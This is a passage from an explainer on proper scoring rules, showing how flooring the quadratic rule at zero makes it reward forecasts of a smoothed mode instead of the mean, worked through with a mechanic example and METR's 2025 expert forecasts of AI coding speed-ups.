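The picture also works for several quantities at once, with a bowl-shaped surface instead of a curve, as *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows. Under the quadratic rule, the expected pay lost by misreporting is then the squared distance between the reported list of means and the true one. *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, proves this assuming that the measured outcomes are right on average. That assumption matters for a single forecast too. If the garage's clock adds ten minutes to every job, the mechanic's best report is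 ten minutes too high, because the rule draws out the mean of the number the garage uses to set the pay.

### Why there are no other rules for the mean

Conversely, Savage proved in 1971 that under mild smoothness conditions, any rule consistent for the mean must have the tangent-line form. Gneiting explains this using what he calls Osband's principle, after unpublished work by Kent Osband.

Suppose a mechanic is sure that a job will take either *a* or *b* hours, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and let *x* be the mean. Write S′(*x*, *y*) for the rate at which the pay changes as the report rises from *x*, when the outcome is *y*. If *x* is the best report, a slight increase must gain nothing on average, so

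*p* S′(*x*, *a*) + (1 − *p*) S′(*x*, *b*) = 0.

Because *x* is the mean, we also have *p*(*a* − *x*) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *x*) = 0. Together, the two equations require S′(*x*, *a*)/(*a* − *x*) to equal S′(*x*, *b*)/(*b* − *x*). The same must hold for every pair of outcomes on opposite sides of *x*, so the ratio can't depend on the outcome. As the report *x* changes, the pay for outcome *y* must therefore change at the rate *h*(*x*)(*y* − *x*), where *h* depends only on the report. Adding up these changes gives the tangent-line formula, with *h*(*x*) as the rate at which the curve's slope increases at *x*.

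Someone designing a rule for the mean therefore chooses only how strongly to penalize a misreport at each level of the forecast and what amount to add for each outcome. The quadratic rule penalizes a misreport of a given size equally at every level. Savage showed that, apart from its scale, squared error is the only penalty in the family that depends solely on the size and direction of the error.

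For quantities that are always positive, another possible curve is −log *x*, which gives the penalty *y*/*x* − log(*y*/*x*) − 1. This penalty depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. It still draws out the ordinary mean, unlike the squared difference between logarithms, because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. The penalty is 0.31 for estimating half the true value and 0.19 for estimating double.

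### Where negative payments come from

The quadratic rule pays less than zero whenever the error exceeds *c*. The table again uses the mechanic's original belief, which includes a 10% chance of a ten-hour job, and keeps B at $50. The mechanic honestly reports 2.6 hours.

| Cut-off distance *c* | Average pay for an honest report | Cost of overstating by an hour | Pay if the job takes ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
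| 8 hours | $44.81 | $0.78 | $7.22 |
| 4 hours | $29.25 | $3.13 | −$121.13 |
| 2 hours | −$33.00 | $12.50 | −$634.50 |
| 1 hour | −$282.00 | $50.00 | −$2,688.00 |

Shortening the cut-off distance *c* strengthens the incentive to be honest, but it also increases the deduction for variance, which the mechanic can't avoid. Halving *c* quadruples both the cost of a misreport and this deduction. Once the variance exceeds *c*², even an honest forecaster loses money on average. With a long cut-off distance the payments stay positive, but exaggerating by an hour costs less than a dollar.

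Eight hours is safe only because this mechanic rules out anything longer than ten. Repair times, prices and incomes have no natural ceiling, so no value of *c* guarantees a positive payment. Changing the curve doesn't help either, because two tangent lines with different slopes move further apart without limit as the outcome grows. If the outcome has no ceiling, no strictly consistent rule of the tangent-line form can keep every payment between zero and a fixed maximum.

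Forecasts of probabilities usually avoid this problem because the report and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The error is therefore never more than 1, and with *c* = 1 the payment never falls below zero. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) includes the range from 0 to 1 in its definition of the quadratic rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a maximum payment of 100, in which an analyst who gives a project a 75% chance of success earns 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. The analyst would earn nothing only by giving a chance of 0% or 100% and being wrong.

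Negative payments return when researchers make the rule steeper or move its baseline. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the quadratic rule in a general form that stays strictly proper for any positive scale and any amount added for each outcome. A researcher might reasonably object to paying $37.50 to someone who answers 50% to everything. The payment $50 × (1 − 4(1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the probability the expert gave to what happened, removes that reward. It still pays $50 for certainty that turns out right but nothing for a report of 50%.

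An honest expert with a 70% belief now earns $8 on average instead of $39.50, and misreporting that belief by ten points costs the expert $2 on average instead of 50 cents. The incentive to report honestly is four times as strong, and the researcher pays about a fifth as much. But an expert who says 90% and is wrong owes $112, and one who was certain and wrong owes $150. Meteorologists' skill scores are also negative for any forecast worse than the reference.

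Some scoring rules for probabilities have no lower limit, however they are scaled. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. If it pays $50 plus $10 times the natural logarithm, a forecaster who gave the outcome a 1% chance still earns about $4, but one who gave it 0.1% owes about $19. One who called it impossible owes an infinite amount. Gneiting and Raftery's definitions allow infinite penalties, but only for forecasters who gave the outcome no chance at all.

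### Why researchers don't collect the money

Researchers who depend on volunteers can't easily collect money from those who lose. *Creating a Domain of Losses in the Laboratory* (2018) deals with this problem in an experiment on losses. Sixty students at Indiana University made a series of choices in which every option lost them money from a starting sum. In half of the rounds, the starting sum was so small that they could finish below zero, and the largest total loss for any student over those rounds was equivalent to $1.11. Nobody had to pay, because each student also earned at least $12.98 from ten rounds with a larger starting sum and received $5 for turning up.

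The first obstacle is recruitment. According to Davis, Joyce and Roelofs, experimental economists commonly pay subjects a fixed sum as part of their earnings to persuade them to volunteer. People who need a fee to turn up are unlikely to come if they might leave owing money. Those who did come would probably be unusually confident or unusually fond of gambling, so their forecasts might not represent anyone else's.

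Ethics review is another obstacle to charging subjects for their losses. A university study normally needs approval from a review board, and in the United States federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers that they can stop at any time without penalty. That promise is hard to reconcile with a debt, since a subject who saw a large loss coming could withdraw. A board would also ask the researchers to justify charging a student $2,688 because of a seized bolt.

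Even with a board's approval, the researcher would have to enforce the debt. Few would sue over $19, and a larger debt would fall on someone who had agreed to spend an hour answering questions. A forecaster who expects nobody to collect will treat every negative payment as zero when choosing what to report. Even if the formula gives −$121, that forecaster has the same incentives as under a rule with a floor at zero.

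Economists call the restriction *limited liability*. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) defines it as requiring all payments to be non-negative, and Liu and Saona describe it as never asking the agent to pay. A researcher can meet this requirement by designing a rule whose payments are never negative, or by keeping the quadratic formula and replacing each negative payment with zero. The second approach changes the forecaster's best report.

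## What happens when negative payments are replaced by zero?

With a floor at zero, the quadratic rule becomes

payment = max(0, *B*(1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*c*²)).

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, replaced negative payments with zero when it paid forecasters in its 2025 study of AI tools and software developers. Forecasters whose error is smaller than the cut-off distance *c* are paid the same as before, and those with larger errors are paid nothing. For example, when the maximum payment is $50 and the cut-off distance is four hours, the mechanic who forecasts 2.6 hours now earns nothing instead of owing $121.13 if a seized bolt makes the job last ten hours.

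The floor never lowers a payment, but it raises the average pay for some forecasts more than for others. Without the floor, the chance of a ten-hour job gives the mechanic a reason to forecast a little higher, because a higher forecast reduces what the mechanic would owe if the job took that long. With the floor, a ten-hour job pays zero whether the forecast was two hours or five, so the mechanic can ignore that chance and base the forecast on likelier outcomes.

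### The best report under a floor

Call the outcomes that lie less than *c* from the report the *window*. Only these outcomes pay anything, so the forecaster's average pay is

*B* × (chance that the outcome falls in the window − *V*/*c*²),

where *V* adds up the squared errors of the outcomes in the window, each multiplied by its probability. A good report therefore has a window that catches a lot of probability, with the outcomes it catches close to the center.

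Now raise the report slightly from *x*. For an outcome *y* in the window, the payment changes at the rate 2*B*(*y* − *x*)/*c*², exactly as it does without the floor. For an outcome outside the window, the payment stays at zero. Some outcomes enter or leave the window as it moves, but they do so at its edge, where the payment is zero anyway, so they make no difference to a small step. At the best report, which we can call *x*\*, the gains and losses must cancel. The distances *y* − *x*\*, weighted by probability, must add up to zero over the window. In other words,

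*x*\* = the mean of the outcomes that lie less than *c* from *x*\*.

Without a floor, the quadratic rule gives the same condition over all outcomes instead of only those in the window, so the forecaster's best report is the mean of their whole belief. The floor also violates the requirement that Savage and Osband found for every rule consistent for the mean, because payments for distant outcomes no longer change with the report.

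The gap between the honest report and the best one follows directly. Let *m* be the mean of the belief. Averaged over every possible outcome, *y* − *x*\* equals *m* − *x*\*. The outcomes in the window contribute nothing to that average, since their distances cancel, so

*m* − *x*\* = the average of (*y* − *x*\*), counting only outcomes outside the window.

Each neglected outcome contributes to the gap between the mean and the best report in proportion to its probability and its distance from the report. For repair times, prices and incomes, the neglected outcomes are mostly high, so the best report is usually below the mean. When a belief has a long tail of low outcomes, the best report is usually above the mean. Neglected outcomes on opposite sides of the report can offset each other.

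If the honest report and the best report have the same outcomes in their windows, a forecaster who reports honestly earns *B* × (chance that the outcome lands in the window) × (*m* − *x*\*)²/*c*² less on average than one who gives the best report. This is the earlier formula for the cost of a misreport multiplied by the chance of being paid at all, but here the forecaster loses the money by reporting honestly.

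### Three beliefs, worked through

Suppose the garage again asks for the length of a job as a multiple of the time in the manufacturer's manual, with *B* at $50 and *c* at 1. The table shows the average pay for three mechanics with different beliefs.

| Mechanic's belief | Report | Average pay without the floor | Average pay with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (70%) or 3 (30%) | 1.6 (mean) | $8.00 | $22.40 |
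| | 1 | −$10.00 | $35.00 |
| 1 (50%), 1.5 (30%) or 3 (20%) | 1.55 (mean) | $21.38 | $32.40 |
| | 1.1875 | $14.80 | $37.66 |
| Anything from 0 to 10, equally likely | 5 (mean) | −$366.67 | $6.67 |
| | 1 | −$1,166.67 | $6.67 |

The mechanic with two possible outcomes expects the job to take either the manual's time or three times as long. The honest report of 1.6 misses by 0.6 in one case and 1.4 in the other, so it earns $32 with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise. Reporting 1 earns the full $50 with the same 70% chance. This best report is 0.6 below the mean. The gap equals the 30% chance of 3, the only outcome outside the window, times its distance of 2 from the report (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). Without the floor, the honest report would earn $8 on average and reporting 1 would lose $10, so the floor reverses the ranking.

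With three possible outcomes, the best report is no longer the most likely outcome. A window around any report near 1 contains both 1 and 1.5. The mean of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities of 50% and 30%, is 1.1875, and reporting it pays $1.41 more on average than reporting 1. This report is 0.3625 below the mean of all three outcomes because it leaves out the outcome 3, which has a 20% chance and lies 1.8125 above it. A mechanic who honestly reports the overall mean of 1.55 earns $5.26 less on average than with the best report, a loss of 14%.

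The third mechanic has no idea how long the job will take. Every report from 1 to 9 earns $6.67 on average, because its window fits entirely inside the range of possible times and contains 20% of the probability. An honest report of 5 is therefore tied for best with every other report from 1 to 9, and the researcher would learn almost nothing from the answer.

### Several candidates, and sudden jumps

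More than one report can equal the mean of its own window. For the belief with outcomes 1, 1.5 and 3, the reports 1.1875, 2.1 and 3 all do, and they earn $37.66, $11.50 and $10 on average. A window centered on 2.1 contains 1.5 and 3 but just misses 1. Moving slightly away from any of the three reports lowers the average pay, so the forecaster has to compare them to find the best.

The same problem arises in computer science when sorting data points into clusters. One way to find where the points are dense is to choose a location that minimizes the sum of min(error², *w*²) over all the points. This is equivalent to maximizing the expected payment under the floored quadratic rule, with the data in place of the forecaster's belief. The usual search method starts somewhere, averages the points within distance *w*, moves to that average and repeats until it stops moving. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos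 (2017), in *On Convergence of Epanechnikov Mean Shift*, prove that no step increases the sum.

A forecaster could use the same procedure. Starting from the honest report of 1.55, the window contains 1 and 1.5, so the first step leads to 1.1875. The window around 1.1875 contains the same two outcomes, so the search ends. Because no step lowers the expected payment, the forecaster can test the honest report with one calculation. If the average of the outcomes within *c* of the true mean differs from the true mean, reporting that average gives a higher expected payment.

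Huang and colleagues also found that the search can stop at the wrong report when an outcome lies exactly at the cut-off distance. Suppose a job takes 1 with a 70% chance and 2 with a 30% chance, and *c* is 1. A report of 1 is the mean of its window, because the outcome 2 lies on the edge and doesn't count. But a slightly higher report earns something if the job takes 2, and it loses almost nothing if the job takes 1. The best report is 1.3, the honest one. They prove that a best report never has an outcome exactly on the edge of its window, so when the search stops at a report that does, they add one such outcome to the average and continue.

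When there are several candidates, a tiny change in belief can switch which one is best. For example, if a mechanic thinks a job will take either 1 or 3, again with *c* at 1, the best report is 1 when the chance of 1 is 51% and 3 when it is 49%, although the mean moves only from 1.98 to 2.02. A researcher who averages reports from mechanics with nearly identical beliefs could see answers at both extremes and conclude that the mechanics disagree.

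A small change in the uninformed mechanic's belief can move the best report just as easily. Suppose the belief is not quite flat, and the height of its curve falls steadily from 0.11 at 0 to 0.09 at 10. The mean drops only from 5 to about 4.83, but the best report jumps to about 0.99, which puts the window as far toward the higher end of the curve as is useful. An honest report earns $6.69 on average and the best report earns $7.20, so telling the truth costs the forecaster 51 cents. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler used the same kind of jump to prove that no scoring rule elicits the mode.

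### The extreme case: a yes-or-no event

The floor does the most damage when the possible outcomes are few and far apart relative to *c*. For a yes-or-no event, the steeper quadratic rule, which pays nothing for answering 50% and at most one dollar, pays 1 − 4(outcome − *p*)² for a reported probability *p*. Its cut-off distance is therefore one half. The payment is positive if the expert gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, and negative if below.

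That pattern is intuitive. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), users expect to gain points when they put more than 50% on the correct answer and lose points when they put less. Adding a floor at zero to this formula keeps the gains and removes the losses. The table shows what happens to an expert who believes the event has a 60% chance.

| Expert's report (true belief 60%) | Average pay without the floor | Average pay with the floor |
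|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1.40 | $0.40 |
| 50% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 60% | $0.04 | $0.22 |
| 80% | −$0.12 | $0.50 |
| 100% | −$0.60 | $0.60 |

With the floor, the expert expects to earn almost three times as much by claiming certainty as by telling the truth. A report earns money only if the outcome falls inside a window that reaches less than half a unit on either side of it. The outcomes 0 and 1 are a full unit apart, so no window contains both, and the best report is whichever outcome the expert thinks is more likely. Experts therefore report 100% if their belief is above 50% and 0% if it is below. An expert who thinks the chance is exactly 50% earns nothing by saying so but expects to earn 50 cents by claiming either extreme. The rule is strictly proper without the floor, but with it the researcher learns no more than under the linear rule.

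### When the floor is harmless

The floor changes nothing if the forecaster's belief spans a range no wider than *c*. Every report inside the range is then within *c* of every outcome the forecaster thinks possible, so the forecaster never expects the floor to apply. A report outside the range earns less than a report at the nearer end, which is closer to every possible outcome. The mean is therefore the best report, as under the ordinary quadratic rule. When *c* is 1, for example, a mechanic who is sure that a job will take between 1 and 1.8 times the manual's time should report honestly, whatever the shape of the belief within that range.

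The floor can reward exaggeration even when the honest report is within the cut-off distance *c* of every outcome. Suppose the rule for a yes-or-no event has a cut-off distance of 0.9, so that it pays 1 − (outcome − *p*)²/0.81 dollars, or zero if that is negative. An expert who believes the event is 85% likely and reports 85% misses by 0.15 or 0.85, so she always earns something, and her average is 84.3 cents. Reporting 100% earns a dollar with an 85% chance and zero otherwise, which averages 85 cents. The floor doesn't change the payments for the honest report, but it removes the 23-cent loss for reporting 100% when the event doesn't happen. With that loss, the honest report would earn more on average.

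For rules of this kind, experts do better by reporting honestly than by claiming certainty only if their belief is between 1 − *c*² and *c*². When *c* is 0.9, experts with beliefs between 19% and 81% still report honestly, and the rest report 0% or 100%. When *c* is 0.8, the honest range shrinks to between 36% and 64%, and when *c* is below about 0.71, no expert reports honestly. Because the experts who exaggerate were already fairly confident, a researcher might easily mistake the effect for overconfidence.

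The floor is also harmless for symmetric beliefs with a single peak, such as bell curves, however wide they are. If such a belief is continuous, its center is the best report under any penalty that depends only on the size of the error and is lowest for a perfect forecast. Gneiting attributes this general result to a 1969 paper by Granger.

The floored quadratic rule pays the same amount as the following lottery pays on average. The researcher draws a distance at random between 0 and *c*, with the likelihood of each distance proportional to its length, and pays *B* if the forecast error is smaller than that distance. The chance of drawing a distance longer than a given error *e* is 1 − *e*²/*c*² for errors up to *c* and zero for larger errors. Each draw is a cut-off payment, for which the best report is the midpoint of the most probable interval of the right width. For a symmetric belief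 with one peak, that interval is centered on the peak at every width, so the same report is best for every draw and therefore for the floored rule.

The floor does weaken the incentive to find that center. For small misreports, the cost is the cost under the ordinary quadratic rule multiplied by

(chance of landing in the window) − *c* × (sum of the belief curve's heights at the window's two edges)

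The second term appears because a window that shifts off-center picks up new outcomes on one side, which offsets part of the loss. The table gives the result for a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Cost of a small misreport, compared with no floor |
|---|---|
| One third of *c* | 97% |
| One half of *c* | 74% |
| Equal to *c* | 20% |
| Twice *c* | 3% |

A very unsure forecaster therefore has no reason to misreport, but also hardly any reason to be careful. The mechanic with the flat belief had a more severe form of the same problem.

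Both conditions matter. If a job will take 1 or 3 with equal chances, the belief is symmetric but has two peaks. When the cut-off *c* is 1, the honest report of 2 is always off by exactly that much and earns nothing, while a report of 1 or 3 earns $25 on average. Gneiting notes that symmetry alone is enough for penalties that keep growing at least as fast as the error, such as absolute and squared error. This doesn't cover the floored rule, because its penalty stops growing once the error reaches *c*.

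A single peak without symmetry isn't enough to make the honest report the best one either. Suppose a mechanic's belief about a job follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which peaks at zero and has a long tail. With *c* at 1 and *B* at $50, the best report is about 0.59, which is below even the median of 0.69. It earns $32.38 on average, against $27.07 for the honest report of 1.

### What the floored rule draws out

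Like absolute error and the cut-off payment, the floored rule is a sound way to pay for a forecast of some number other than the mean. The first step in finding that number is to blur the curve that represents the forecaster's belief, replacing its height at each point with a weighted average of the heights nearby. The weights come from a fixed bump-shaped curve called a *kernel*, and a wider kernel averages over a wider range.

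The relevant bump here is the *Epanechnikov kernel*, which has a height of ¾(1 − *u*²) when *u* is between −1 and 1 and is zero everywhere else. Here *u* is the distance from the center divided by the chosen width. If that width is *c*, the kernel has the same shape as the floored payment, and the forecaster's average pay for reporting *x* is

(4/3) × *B* × *c* × (height of the blurred curve at *x*).

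The best report is therefore the value where the blurred curve is highest, or a *smoothed mode*. The uninformed mechanic's blurred curve has a height of 0.1 everywhere between 1 and 9, which gives the $6.67 from the table.

A researcher who adds a floor to the quadratic rule unintentionally produces a formula that statisticians use to find the most likely value of a quantity, the Epanechnikov kernel. It is named after V. A. Epanechnikov, who published work in 1969 on estimating probability curves from data, and Huang and colleagues note that it gives the smallest mean squared error of any kernel for that job in large samples. In *modal regression*, researchers fit a line that predicts the most likely value of a quantity instead of its average value. In *Kernel Selection for Modal Linear Regression*, Yamasaki and Tanaka (2020) compare kernels for this method and recommend two, including the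 Epanechnikov kernel. They warn that the quantity to be maximized may have several peaks and broad flat stretches, so users often have to repeat the search from many starting points. A forecaster's expected payment under a floor can have the same peaks and flat stretches.

Dimitriadis and colleagues define the general version, the *generalized modal midpoint*. For a kernel *K* and a width δ, it is the report *x* that maximizes the average of *K*((*x* − *y*)/δ). If the kernel is a flat block, this is the midpoint of the modal interval, which is the best report under the cut-off payment. If the kernel is Epanechnikov and δ = *c*, it is the best report under the floored quadratic rule.

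The two kernels can give different best reports at the same distance. For the mechanic who thinks the job will take one, two, three or ten hours, the best report under a cut-off payment with an hour's leeway was two hours. Under the floored quadratic rule with *c* at one hour, a report of two hours earns nothing if the job takes one hour or three, because both are exactly one hour away. The best report is about 1.43 hours, the probability-weighted mean of one and two hours.

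### Does the published theorem apply?

A theorem by Dimitriadis and colleagues about the generalized modal midpoint would be convenient to apply here. It shows that the midpoint exists at every width for any sufficiently smooth belief with a single highest point, and that it approaches the true mode as the width shrinks to zero. If the belief also has no other local peaks and the kernel is smooth, the average slope of the penalty is zero only at the midpoint, which makes it possible to test forecasts against outcomes.

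But the theorem does not cover the floored rule, because it assumes that the kernel is positive everywhere on the number line, and the Epanechnikov kernel is zero beyond a distance of *c*. Without this assumption, the third part can fail. If both the kernel and the belief have limited range, a report far from every possible outcome always earns zero. Small changes to the report make no difference, so the average slope is zero there too. A test based on the slope would accept a forecast of 50 from a mechanic who rules out anything above 10. For this reason, Dimitriadis and colleagues use a bell-shaped kernel, which never reaches zero. A footnote adds that the third part also holds for some other kernels if the belief is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its curve never bends upward. Bell curves and exponential curves are log-concave, but the log-normal curve, a common model for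 durations and incomes, is not.

A forecaster choosing a report needs weaker conditions than a statistician testing one, because the forecaster has no reason to choose a report that always earns zero. Suppose the curve of the forecaster's beliefs rises steadily to one peak and then falls steadily. If the report is more than *c* above the peak, the whole window lies on the falling side, where lower outcomes are likelier than higher ones. The mean of the window is then below the report, so the forecaster gains by lowering the report. The same reasoning rules out reports more than *c* below the peak. The best report is therefore within *c* of the mode, the same bound that Canen and Chakraborty proved for cut-off payments, and it must approach the mode as *c* shrinks.

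Such a belief has only one best report. At that report, the rising part of the curve within the window exactly balances the falling part. If the forecaster reports a higher value, the kernel puts less weight on the rising part and more on the falling part, so average pay declines and does not recover. The best report can jump suddenly between distant values only if the belief has at least two peaks or is nearly flat.

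### From the mean to the mode

When the cut-off distance *c* is at least as wide as the belief's range, the floored rule elicits the mean exactly. As *c* shrinks, the value it elicits moves closer to the mode. Yamasaki and Tanaka describe a similar progression for modal regression with a bell-shaped kernel, which approaches ordinary least-squares regression, and so the mean, as the kernel becomes very wide.

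The table uses the earlier example of the mechanic who assigns probabilities of 40% to one hour, 30% to two, 20% to three and 10% to ten, with *B* at $50. The honest report is 2.6 hours throughout.

| Cut-off distance *c* | Best report with the floor | Average pay for the best report | Average pay for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.6 hours | $44.81 | $44.81 |
| 4 hours | 1.78 hours | $43.26 | $41.36 |
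| 2 hours | 1.78 hours | $38.06 | $30.45 |
| 1 hour | 1.43 hours | $26.43 | $18.00 |

When *c* is eight hours, the honest report of 2.6 is still the best one. The mechanic's belief covers nine hours, which is more than *c*, so the mechanic could instead ignore the ten-hour outcome and report 1.78, the mean of the other three. That would earn $44.57, only 25 cents less than the honest report. If the researcher lowered *c* to just under 7.8 hours, the best report would drop abruptly from 2.6 to 1.78, even though an honest report would still be within *c* of every outcome.

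The best report is the same for any cut-off distance *c* between two and four hours, because the same three outcomes are in the window. Shortening *c* within that range only raises the cost to the mechanic of reporting honestly, from $1.90 to $7.61. A shorter cut-off distance strengthens the mechanic's incentive to report the mean when there is no floor, but strengthens the incentive to report something else when there is one.

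A researcher who knows about the floor can't correct for it afterward, because the mechanic's report doesn't contain the information needed to add back what was left out. If the seized bolt made the job last a hundred hours instead of ten, the mean of the mechanic's belief would rise from 2.6 hours to 11.6, but with a cut-off distance of four hours the best report would still be 1.78.

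## How much does the floor distort forecasts in practice?

METR's 2025 trial of AI tools is a useful test case because METR published its payment formula, a summary of the forecasts it collected, and a warning that the formula was improper. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI.

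While the trial was still running, METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut working time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

### What METR asked and what it offered

METR sent the experts a description of the trial, a list of the projects and some preliminary figures on the programmers' experience with AI tools. It asked them to predict *S*, the average time a task takes without AI divided by the average time with AI allowed. An *S* of 2 means that AI halves the time, 1 means that it makes no difference, and 0.5 means that it doubles the time. For each forecast METR offered

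max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guessed answer)²)).

This is the quadratic rule with a floor at zero, a maximum payment *B* of $50 and a cut-off distance *c* of 1. About a third of the experts had a maximum of $100 instead, which doubles every payment but does not change a risk-neutral forecaster's best report.

In a footnote, Becker and colleagues acknowledge that flooring the reward at zero makes the rule improper, so experts may not maximize their reward by reporting their true belief. They chose the rule "for simplicity and clarity". The footnote gives no estimate of how much this matters.

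The instructions asked for a prediction of *S* without specifying the mean, the median or the most likely value, so an expert could learn which report would pay best only from the formula. Without the floor, that report is the mean of the expert's belief. The distortion is therefore the gap between that mean and the report that pays best with the floor.

### What the experts earned

A 19% slowdown corresponds to an *S* of 1/1.19, or about 0.84. Any forecast above 1.84, a time saving of about 46%, missed by more than 1 and earned nothing. That includes a forecast that AI would make programmers twice as fast. An expert who predicted the economists' average saving of 39% earned about $19, and one who predicted the machine-learning experts' average of 38% earned about $20.

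The table gives summary statistics for the two groups. It shows each forecast of time saved converted back into a ratio, and the payment for someone with a $50 maximum.

| Forecaster | Time saved | Ratio *S* | Payment | Payment without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist, cautious quartile | 26.3% | 1.36 | $37 | $37 |
| Economist, median | 37.5% | 1.60 | $21 | $21 |
| Economist, optimistic quartile | 56.0% | 2.27 | $0 | −$53 |
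| Economist, most optimistic | 80.0% | 5 | $0 | −$815 |
| Machine learning, cautious quartile | 20.2% | 1.25 | $41 | $41 |
| Machine learning, median | 33.3% | 1.50 | $28 | $28 |
| Machine learning, optimistic quartile | 55.5% | 2.25 | $0 | −$49 |
| Machine learning, most optimistic | 88.9% | 9 | $0 | −$3,279 |

In both groups the optimistic quartile is past the 46% line and the median is short of it, so between 23 and 44 of the 88 experts hit the floor. If forecasts are spread evenly between the quartiles, about 34 did, or nearly two in five. But people tend to give round answers, and if many said exactly 2, the true number is higher.

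No machine-learning expert predicted a slowdown. The most cautious predicted no effect, which earned almost $49. At least one economist predicted a slowdown, with an *S* of 0.55, meaning that tasks would take 82% longer. That forecast earned about $46, but it may have been a mistake. If the economist inverted the ratio, 0.55 would mean a time saving of 45%, much like everyone else's forecast.

These payments assume that METR used its main estimate as the true answer. That estimate comes from a regression that corrects for the AI-allowed tasks having been slightly harder. But the instructions defined *S* as a simple ratio of average times, and in the raw data tasks took 34% longer with AI. If METR used that ratio, *S* is 0.75, forecasts that AI would save more than about 43% of the time would have earned nothing, and the average forecasts would have earned only $11 to $12.

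The number of forecasters who end up at the floor also depends on luck. METR (2026) has since estimated that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI on later tasks, though it considers the data very weak evidence. If the first trial had found the same reduction, the average forecast would have earned about $42, and only about a quarter of the experts would have ended up at the floor.

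### How far the best report moves

The floor affects a forecast only through what the expert thought possible when making it, so the number of experts who earned nothing doesn't measure the distortion. An expert who was sure that *S* would be between 1.5 and 1.9 had an incentive to report the mean honestly, even though that forecast earned little or nothing.

METR didn't collect the experts' full beliefs, so any estimate of the distortion has to assume what they were. A natural choice for a ratio is the *log-normal* distribution, which rules out negative values and in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. Under this assumption, an expert whose median is 1.5 thinks a ratio above 3 is as likely as one below 0.75. We measure the width of the belief by its *log-spread*, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the ratio.

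The four experts in the table all have a median of 1.5, which was the median forecast among the machine-learning experts. Each expert's best report equals the mean of the outcomes less than 1 away from that report. The last column shows how much an honest expert gives up on average when the maximum payment is $50.

| Log-spread | Range with a two-thirds chance | Honest report (mean) | Best report with the floor | Chance that an honest report earns nothing | Cost of honesty |
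|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.23 to 1.83 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.4% | under $0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 to 2.02 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 4% | $0.14 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 to 2.24 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 10% | $0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 to 2.73 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 30% | $4.82 |

The distortion grows much faster than the uncertainty. Doubling the log-spread from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the gap between the honest report and the one that maximizes expected payment from 0.06 to 0.51. METR could have ignored the problem at 0.3. At 0.6, an expert would maximize their expected payment by forecasting a time saving of 22% when the mean of their belief about the ratio corresponds to 44%.

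Which row is realistic depends on how uncertain the experts were. They were predicting an estimate from a small trial, so even someone who knew the true effect of AI would have been a little unsure what the trial would find. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown, 2% to 39%, implies a log-spread of about 0.08 from sampling error alone. The experts' uncertainty about the true effect was surely larger.

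The experts' disagreement is a rough guide to the distortion. The distance between the quartiles of their forecasts matches a log-spread of about 0.38 for the economists and 0.43 for the machine-learning experts. An expert whose own uncertainty was as wide as the group's spread would belong in the 0.4 row, where the distortion is noticeable but reporting honestly costs less than a dollar.

The result is also a guide to how uncertain experts should have been. An expert with a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.2 gave a ratio of 0.84 or lower about a 1 in 500 chance. With a log-spread of 0.4, the chance was 1 in 14. Experts with a sensible amount of doubt would therefore have been in the lower half of the table, but experts are often overconfident, and those who were very sure had little reason to shade their forecasts.

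### Why the floor doesn't explain the experts' optimism

In every row of the table, the floor pushes the forecast down, towards a smaller speed-up and so towards the result that METR found. The flawed rule under which METR paid the experts therefore does not explain why they were far too optimistic.

The floor mostly lets the expert ignore very large speed-ups, which pull the mean up. With a forecast of 1.6, it removes the penalty for any outcome below 0.6 or above 2.6. An outcome below 0.6 would mean that AI made tasks take at least 67% longer, which few experts would have considered likely. An outcome above 2.6 would mean a time saving of more than 62%, which several experts predicted. The ratio also can't go below zero, so a low outcome is never more than 1.6 away from this forecast, while a high outcome can be any distance away.

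Experts who thought in terms of time saved would have produced the same kind of skew. Suppose someone gives equal chances to tasks taking 50% and 80% of the usual time, a belief that is symmetric around 65%. As ratios of usual time to new time, these outcomes are 2 and 1.25. Their mean is 1.625, which is higher than the 1.54 that corresponds to 65%.

The floor can push a forecast up if the long tail is on the low side. For example, an expert might see an 80% chance that *S* is 1.9 and a 20% chance that AI gets in the way and *S* is 0.7. Honestly reporting the mean, 1.66, earns $38.48 on average. Reporting 1.9 earns $40 on average, because the expert has an 80% chance of receiving the full $50 and the floor cancels the loss otherwise. Even the honest forecast would have been almost twice the true answer.

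For the floor to account for most of the error, the experts would have needed very strange beliefs. Suppose an expert honestly expects no effect on average, with a mean of 1, but reports 1.6 because that pays best. The gap of 0.6 has to come from neglected outcomes below 0.6. Each contributes its probability times its distance from the report, which is at most 1.6. So the expert must have given at least a 37.5% chance (0.6 ÷ 1.6) to AI making tasks take 67% longer or worse.

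The programmers provide a further check because METR paid them $150 an hour regardless of how accurate their forecasts were, so they had no floor to exploit. They also predicted a large time saving, and even after the trial they estimated a saving of 20%.

### A distortion that works the other way

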